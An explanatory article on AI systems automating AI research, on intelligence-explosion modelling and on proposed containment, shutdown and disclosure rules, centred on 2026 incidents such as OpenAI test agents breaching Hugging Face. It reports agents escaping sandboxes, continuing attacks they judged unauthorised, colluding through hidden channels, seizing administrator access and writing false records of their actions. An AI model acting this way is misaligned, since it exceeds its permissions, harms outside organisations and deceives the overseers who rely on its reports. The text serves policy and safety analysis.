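# Containment, shutdown and disclosure rules for the automation of AI research

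## How AI is used to build AI, and why limits are proposed

AI research automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of designing, training, testing or improving AI systems. It is now normal practice at the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Taken far enough, it would become recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about such a loop in the 1960s, when nobody could test the idea. Since 2024, scientists, lawmakers and some of the developers have proposed limits on automating AI research: sealed environments for the AI systems that do the research, powers to switch those systems off, and duties to tell outsiders what the systems are doing.

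### Which parts of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own practice, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing infrastructure and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. This more detailed list is meant to show which parts of the work a rising benchmark score covers and which it doesn't.

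Coding is the most automated part of building AI. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

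Claude is also very good at experiments whose goal someone else has set. With each new model Anthropic repeats the same exercise: Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The size of the multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so the comparison between models means more than the number itself.)

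The evidence is thinner for training and testing. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic, training jobs began crashing by the tens of thousands, and an engineer asked Claude to find the cause. Claude isolated the faulty setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days. Claude also now checks proposed code changes for defects. Anthropic examined past incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that such a check would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them.

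People still come up with most of the ideas in AI research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In another test Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often help catch a researcher's mistakes,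 but it can't yet replace a good researcher's judgment.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works autonomously). At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Claude writes most of the code (the 80% figure), but the 26% figure means that in most tasks a person still makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.

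The index relies on Claude to measure Claude's own share of the work, which is an obvious weakness. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels. The 26% figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is harder to dismiss, because both figures use the same scale.

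### How the loop could speed up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) asks what happens if this continues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software. Better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a better model can join the research almost immediately.

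The loop has two steps. First, once AI systems match expert researchers, a developer can run a great many of them. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 to do one researcher's work for a day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ today, though Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. Second, this automated workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

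Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*. This measure reflects how much harder research gets as the easy ideas run out, and is roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. After full automation, doubling software quality also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If *r* is below 1, the doubled workforce achieves less than one further doubling of quality, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. While *r* is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last.

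Chan and colleagues write this as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality, E is effective research labour, λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is *r*. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β).

The numbers come from an earlier analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace for training efficiency, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. The growth rate reaches ten times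 its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The arithmetic is sound, but *r* is uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval extends below 1, where the loop would die out, and in one case it reaches 0.38. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the apparent software progress may be the effect of more hardware, which would make the true *r* lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which would make it higher. Finally, nine doublings means software about 500 times better than today's, with growth far above the few percent a year at which economists have checked equations of this form.

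Diminishing returns are the first of four frictions that Chan and colleagues list, and the only one that *r* captures. The second is a shortage of computing power or data. The limited evidence suggests that a software-only explosion cannot happen if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but that it can if small experiments predict large ones well enough. Data may also run short, because the supply of internet text looks too small to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, although models can learn from their own checked attempts in mathematics and coding.

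The third friction is work that is hard to automate. Anthropic already faces a mild form of this, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. The fourth is waiting time, since a training run can last three months or more regardless of the researchers' skill.

Computing power is probably the most important constraint to watch. Whether small experiments are good enough is an empirical question, and the developers hold most of the data needed to answer it.

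### What could go wrong

Rapid progress is dangerous where defences move slowly. AI might speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and give it to each person. In computer security the mismatch may be smaller, because attacks and repairs can both run at machine speed.

Human oversight could also weaken. As people hand over more of the research, they lose chances to notice mistakes and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions, could then pass its flaws on to its successors or escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they hacked the company Hugging Face. Figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* indicate how thinly Anthropic already spreads human attention. About 30,000 agents were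 at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity each week, and about 50 of those reach a person.

Another concern is that AI could upset the balance of power. States, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this would have a reason to strike first. Limits on AI research carry a similar danger. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly drafted rule could let a government slow down every developer except one it favours.

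They treat all of this as uncertain. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally, which would give societies more time. Laboratory experiments and supply chains would still be slow. AI could speed up safety research as well, though so far it is getting a small share of the resources: about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, and about 12% of the portion used for research by AI itself. (The company counts work that serves safety and capability equally as capability work, so these figures are on the low side.)

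### Evidence that the speed-up has not arrived

Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far fall short of what would trigger an explosion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for a new model, goes further and reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian technology site ixbt.com gives the underlying numbers in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of changes still needed human edits. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to agents rose only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

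DeepMind also tracks its models' progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month after, a 30% faster rate, but the difference is not statistically significant. That does not rule out a real acceleration, because a few months of data could easily be too little to distinguish one from noise. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to investment and computing power. Much of the assessment rests on a survey of 12 senior staff.

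Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, said in a November interview that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models, according to Mathur (2026), *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. In the same interview, he credited investments from six or seven months earlier and denied that there had been any great sudden change, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. His account is compatible with the measurements if AI's help is real but still one contribution among several. Where they conflict, the measurements deserve more weight than an executive's description of his own products.

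Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the organisation's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. That speed-up came too early for automation to explain it, since Claude's share of Anthropic's code was still tiny at that date. Epoch points instead to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Faster progress on benchmarks is therefore not in itself a sign that AI is speeding up its own development.

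Staff surveys don't settle the matter either. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts it more strongly in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and also questions how such gains translate into progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly a fortyfold gain in output, about ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood guesses that about fivefold would be enough. Because informed estimates of this conversion differ by a factor of eight, figures for output per employee can't show how close an intelligence explosion is.

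### From a red line to four safeguards

The case for limits does not depend on an explosion having started, and the first prominent proposal came well before these figures. In 2024, scientists from several countries, including winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), proposed a red line through a forum called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. An AI system could improve itself or another system only if people had explicitly approved the work and taken part in it. This principle is hard to apply. An engineer might, for example, sign off a batch of changes that one copy of Claude wrote and another reviewed. If that counts as explicit approval, the red line forbids very little, but if it doesn't, much of today's frontier development already crosses it.

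*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) attaches four safeguards to two thresholds. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors come from Western institutions and Chinese ones such as Fudan and Tsinghua universities.

A developer reaches the lower threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering, meaning that giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, the developer should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, without relying on AI to assess the evidence unless it has a compelling reason to trust that AI. It should also have tools to detect agents egregiously misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs,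 and a plan for restricting the agents or shutting them down.

The higher threshold applies to AI agents that could improve rapidly, say within a year, to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths. This improvement would have to take less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. By that point, developers should rapidly disclose to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. They should also have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software.

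Anthropic has arguably passed the lower threshold. If its researchers really produce four times as much with AI, they would lose three-quarters of their output without it. Even if AI only doubled their output, giving it up would be like losing half the staff. Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as communication tools that bind no individual or company, so passing one has no automatic consequences.

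### Containment, shutdown and disclosure

Binding versions of these ideas take three forms. The first, containment, uses technical and organisational barriers to keep an AI system inside an approved environment. Chan and colleagues suggest, for instance, restricting certain tests and uses of automated research systems to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Containment matters even for models that the public never sees, because much of the research happens through internal deployment, where a developer uses a model inside the company, often before releasing it or without ever doing so.

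Emergency shutdown means halting or restricting a running AI system or workload because of an incident or imminent danger. It can range from cutting off one agent's access to pausing a whole research workload in a data centre. Mandatory disclosure is a duty to tell a government, auditor, funder, journal or the public how AI was used and what went wrong. The other two measures depend heavily on disclosure, because an authority cannot order a shutdown in response to an escape it does not know about.

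Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The same demand applies to all three measures, and coverage, evidence and penalties belong on the list too. That makes six questions to ask of any order, bill, company policy or funding rule:

- Whom does it cover: every user of AI, or only developers above some level of computing power or revenue?
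- What triggers it: an incident, a measured capability, a date?
- Who decides that the trigger has occurred?
- What evidence do they have, and does it come from the developer alone?
- What sanction follows if someone breaks the rule?
- When does it end, and who can lift it?

The 2024 red line answers the first two questions in outline and leaves the other four open. The 2025 safeguards define coverage and thresholds more exactly, and they suggest some evidence to watch, such as the volume of code that agents write. But they don't specify who would judge whether a developer has reached a threshold, what the penalty for ignoring one would be, or when the safeguards could be lifted.

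## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and rules for containment

The best-documented failure of containment so far happened in July 2026, during a routine safety exercise at OpenAI. The company was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which it never planned to release, could attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which left the isolated test environment as the main barrier. AI agents under test left that environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

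The numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Roughly 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, ended up in contact, and about 700 took part in the attack.

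### Who could have stopped the test

OpenAI had warnings before July. According to its technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled incident response in early July still did not know about the messages.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using an internal service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage of that service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and told the supplier. Testing resumed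 on 7 July, and the breach of Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

Some people could have acted on the signal, but on 27 June the staff had no rule for which signals require a stop. This is much easier to see in hindsight. When a test is meant to measure hacking, an alert about hacking looks a lot like a sign that the test is working. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause, isolate or restart a run, which suggests that this was unclear at the time.

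Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, but its staff did not at first link it to the intrusion. They found the link on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and made a public statement on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI had gone a week without knowing that its agents had broken in.

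Switching everything off took even longer. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after the 19 July alert, but staff did not report that all workloads using this family of models were down until 23 July. Training and use of the main model ended on 25 July, and on 29 July staff found one more version still running. A developer ordered to shut a model down can stop only the copies it can locate, which is a problem for any law on emergency shutdown, including the AI Kill Switch Act that followed the incident.

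Hugging Face had the strongest claim to a warning, but OpenAI did not tell it until 20 July that OpenAI's agents might be responsible for the breach. In an update to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners. State officials became involved only after the public disclosure. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

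Nearly all of this account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions, but excluded its own investigation process and remedies from the scope. Their report is therefore a fairly independent check on the agents' behaviour, but not on the managers'. Wijk and colleagues also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have to consider this.

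### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI put its remedies under four headings: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response.

The security measures remove all direct and indirect internet access from high-risk workloads. These workloads run behind two independent layers of network isolation, so one failure should not be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI will also use its own models to attack these barriers continually, because a few unrelated changes may make a secure environment insecure.

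Monitoring means using automated systems to read the agents' reasoning and actions as they work. OpenAI already had such monitors on many training runs, but not on the July tests. The company estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It improved these monitors with knowledge of the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well they would have worked.

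The alignment work concerns how models behave when they are stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop, instead of trying ever riskier ways around it. It is also setting severity thresholds at which it will interrupt a training run.

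The change to incident response is probably the most important, because it makes pausing the default for the most severe alerts. Responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

OpenAI decides whether an alert like the one on 27 June counts as severe and when a run may restart. A group of its own safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the remedies. A developer that bends such a rule under commercial pressure is accountable only to itself.

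### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because supposedly sealed tests had a live internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a routine test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Axios reported that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

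### Ordinary security failures, or something else?

News coverage often described these agents as having gone "rogue". In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, the journalist Glyn Moody (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the real issues. A good deal of evidence supports an ordinary explanation. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's values. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude took the real systems it found for part of the exercise. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the testers at AISI had deliberately provided internet access and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do with it.

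OpenAI's follow-up tests support the same conclusion. OpenAI ran the same kind of evaluation with safeguards it already had but had not applied before, namely the instructions and software that its customers get. The tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

The choice of word could also affect who is to blame. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins complained that OpenAI's announcement was public relations first and an apology second. He also noted that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. If the agents acted entirely on their own, it is hard to say who knowingly did the hacking.

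The reply is that ordinary failures explain how the agents got out, but not why they kept going. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, and then carried on. Others recognised the same thing and refused, so the situation did not force the choice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came to recognise in four separate runs that its target was real, and didn't stop in any of them. In a later assessment, Anthropic put newer models through a simulation of one incident. They took harmful actions much less often than the earlier model, but still at "concerning rates". (They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so this is weak evidence about how they would treat a real target.)

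Moody's own article complicates his case by relaying the investigators' findings that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. He also concedes that it is hard to describe this in words that don't sound human. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column written soon after the disclosure, complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what had happened.

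The two explanations are compatible. Careless organisations gave the agents an opening, and the agents' persistence turned it into a breach. Whoever writes a containment rule needs to assume that the system inside will search for gaps, whether or not "rogue" is the right word for it. That is a much harder standard to meet than preventing accidental leaks. Better training and instructions help, but a hundredfold reduction from 700 such agents would still leave about seven, and they could recruit others, as agents did in July.

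### What a containment rule has to specify

It makes sense to apply containment rules whenever a highly capable model runs without its normal safeguards and has tools it can use to act, whatever the work's purpose, its location or the type of organization. Whoever operates the environment would then have to contain it. A rule limited to tests of hacking ability would not have covered the early warnings at OpenAI in May, which occurred during ordinary training runs. A rule limited to a developer's own premises would not have covered Anthropic's incidents, which involved an environment that Irregular had built. A rule limited to companies would leave out AISI, a public body.

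OpenAI now roughly scales its monitoring requirements to a model's capability. If a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring of its reasoning during all reinforcement learning and evaluations. For models of the more powerful Astra class, the requirement extends to every use with tools. Biology laboratories also have graded containment levels, but biologists usually know which organism they are working with. AI developers run evaluations because they don't yet know what a new model can do, so they have to base the containment level on a forecast. The cautious forecast is that the new model is more capable than its predecessor until tests show otherwise.

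Self-certification of test environments failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment before July, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. At Anthropic, neither the company nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open. An outside inspector who tried to reach the internet from inside the test would very likely have caught Anthropic's problem, but might well have passed OpenAI's environment. Certification can therefore catch mistakes, but it can't guarantee that a capable system won't find a new flaw. Any containment standard will have this limit, including those in Representative Ro Khanna's bill on self-improving AI. A certificate should lapse whenever the environment or the model changes substantially.

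**What the operator logs.** Anthropic could find its incidents only because it had kept the records. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached real systems, the earliest in April. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Someone, or more realistically an automated monitor, therefore has to check every run, preferably while it is still going. OpenAI's transcripts contained false records, so the log must also be kept where the agents can't alter it. Even then, reading the log is hard. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable".

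A disclosure rule has to specify which breaches an operator must report and how fast. If the duty covers only harm to outsiders, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until 20 July. If it covers any unauthorised exit from the approved environment, the reporting period would have started in late May. The lower threshold is clearly better for catching problems early, but there has to be some threshold, because a regulator who received every transcript that a developer's automated monitors flag would learn very little. It seems sensible to require a report for any unauthorised connection to the outside, whether or not it does damage. This would also cover an earlier case that Moody describes, in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board in May. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public.

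Deadlines matter because victims often don't know that an incident has happened. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A deadline that runs from discovery is not enough by itself, because agents can act for days before anyone notices. AISI opened an investigation within an hour of noticing unusual activity on 28 July, according to Cyber Daily. But the activity had begun three days earlier, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. The attempts failed and caused no known harm.

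### Air gaps and what they would cost

Chan and colleagues suggest isolated environments, such as air-gapped networks, for certain tests and uses of automated research systems. The isolation is meant to stop people or AI systems from taking out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or sensitive research results, and to contain systems that try to escape human control. They cite the Hugging Face incident to illustrate the danger of escape. The proposal is one item in a list of options, and they don't specify which tests and uses it would cover, who would inspect the environments, or what the penalty would be.

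A real air gap would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents, because an open connection caused each of them. It would also have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face. But an isolated facility also needs internal barriers. An air gap would not have stopped the agents from contacting one another, or from gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, as they did on 19 July, because the agents and the cluster would all have been on the same side of the gap.

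The cost of an air gap depends on how much work has to move behind it. AI agents that do research install software, look up papers, edit a shared codebase and start jobs on large computing clusters that many teams use. OpenAI's test environment was indirectly connected to the internet because some tasks needed software packages or web pages. In a sealed facility, staff would have to copy in the software, papers, web pages and code and keep them current, and the developer would have to set aside computers that other projects could not use.

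OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the cost and delay that strict controls cause, but no figures. In July it accepted such controls "at the cost of research velocity". It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It also chose to do this work all at once and after an emergency, which is presumably the most expensive way.

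Isolation can also make the tests worse. AISI deliberately included internet access in its evaluation because a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. Developers choose safeguards partly based on such results, so underestimating the danger is also a safety problem. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realistic testing against the risk. As an intermediate option, OpenAI now gives some high-risk workloads a stored copy of web content and decides case by case whether other research can fetch live pages.

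The case for a strict air gap is strongest for tests of the most capable models with their safeguards removed. These tests are a limited part of a developer's work, and they combine the greatest ability to escape with the fewest restraints. Extending the requirement to all automated research would end the present way of building models, because it would cut off the tens of thousands of agents that Anthropic alone has at work. Some advocates of a slowdown might welcome that, but then they should argue for it as a limit on the pace of research, not as a security measure. For most automated research, restricted networks, continuous monitoring and a firm rule for stopping look like a better tradeoff.

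Whoever approves the environments would also gain considerable power. Chan and colleagues warn about favouritism towards one company, which a certifier could show by delaying its rivals' applications. Published criteria and a deadline for each decision would reduce that risk.

### Measuring containment in national policy

Governments have few yardsticks for judging whether their own rules on containment are adequate. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, offer one, developed with seven countries and the European Union in view. Evaluators score a country's laws, strategies and official guidance from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a detailed one) on a long list of indicators. Three of these concern containment:

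- **Research guidelines.** The top score requires comprehensive guidelines and funding for research into containment techniques.
- **Deployment restrictions.** The top score requires restrictions on any AI system that its operators cannot adequately contain or isolate.
- **Emergency protocols.** The top score requires comprehensive plans for a containment failure, including backup containment.

A separate indicator covers the power to override an AI system or shut it down in an emergency.

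Containment makes up 4% of the framework's overall score, because it is one of five equally weighted criteria in the safety category, which is itself one of five equally weighted categories. A country with no containment provisions would score only 0.16 points lower on the five-point scale than an otherwise identical country with perfect ones. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend reading the results category by category, but assessing containment requires looking at the individual indicators.

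Those indicators also fit the 2026 incidents imperfectly. The first covers research into containment methods, rather than the containment of AI research itself. The second covers restrictions on deployment, but the main model in the July incident was an internal prototype under test. A country could earn full marks on both and still have no rule for the test environment that failed. Other parts of the framework cover testing, audits and monitoring, and could capture some of this, but a more direct indicator would score whether the law requires isolation during internal testing and who has to verify it.

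Prabhakar and colleagues say they score written policies and do not estimate how well anyone enforces them. That limit matters a great deal for containment. In June 2026, OpenAI had an isolated environment, a monitoring tool that raised the alarm, and staff on call to respond.

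## The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. No American law gave anyone the power to halt an AI system, so officials used an export-control directive. The directive concerned access to models that Anthropic had already released and did not order a stop to research, training or testing. But it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and an authority that tried to stop an AI research project would face most of the same problems.

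### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, so small AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and passed risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations that defend computer systems could use it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable and heard no objection.

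On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The directive itself arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

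The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using both models inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

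Access came back in stages. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, in what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described as a fragile truce.

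### The stated reason and Anthropic's objections

In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Press reports offered several explanations. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, listed Amazon's warning, concern about unauthorised Chinese access, and fears about cybersecurity. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

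That order was Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump had signed on 2 June. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners receive them. The National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements.

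The executive order's framework was voluntary, so releasing a model couldn't violate it, and the order gave no legal basis for the withdrawal. An administration official nevertheless told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would now have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime", which is close to what the order had disclaimed ten days earlier.

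Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. The technique had turned up minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Nobody had shown the company that any harm had resulted. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

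Anthropic had an interest in saying this. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, also thought the response was out of proportion to Amazon's findings, although Anthropic had supplied the report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company later tested could reproduce the most serious finding, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that promptly fixing the problem or pausing would have avoided the order.

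On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this flaw. The government may have known more than it disclosed, but outsiders cannot check.

### Perez's theory of stopping

The legal scholar Oren Perez opens a long study of how law stops dangerous technology with this case. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the phrase "kill switch" is misleading. A switch is a device, whereas stopping is a practice that also needs people with authority and rules for using it. Perez divides the problem into four parts:

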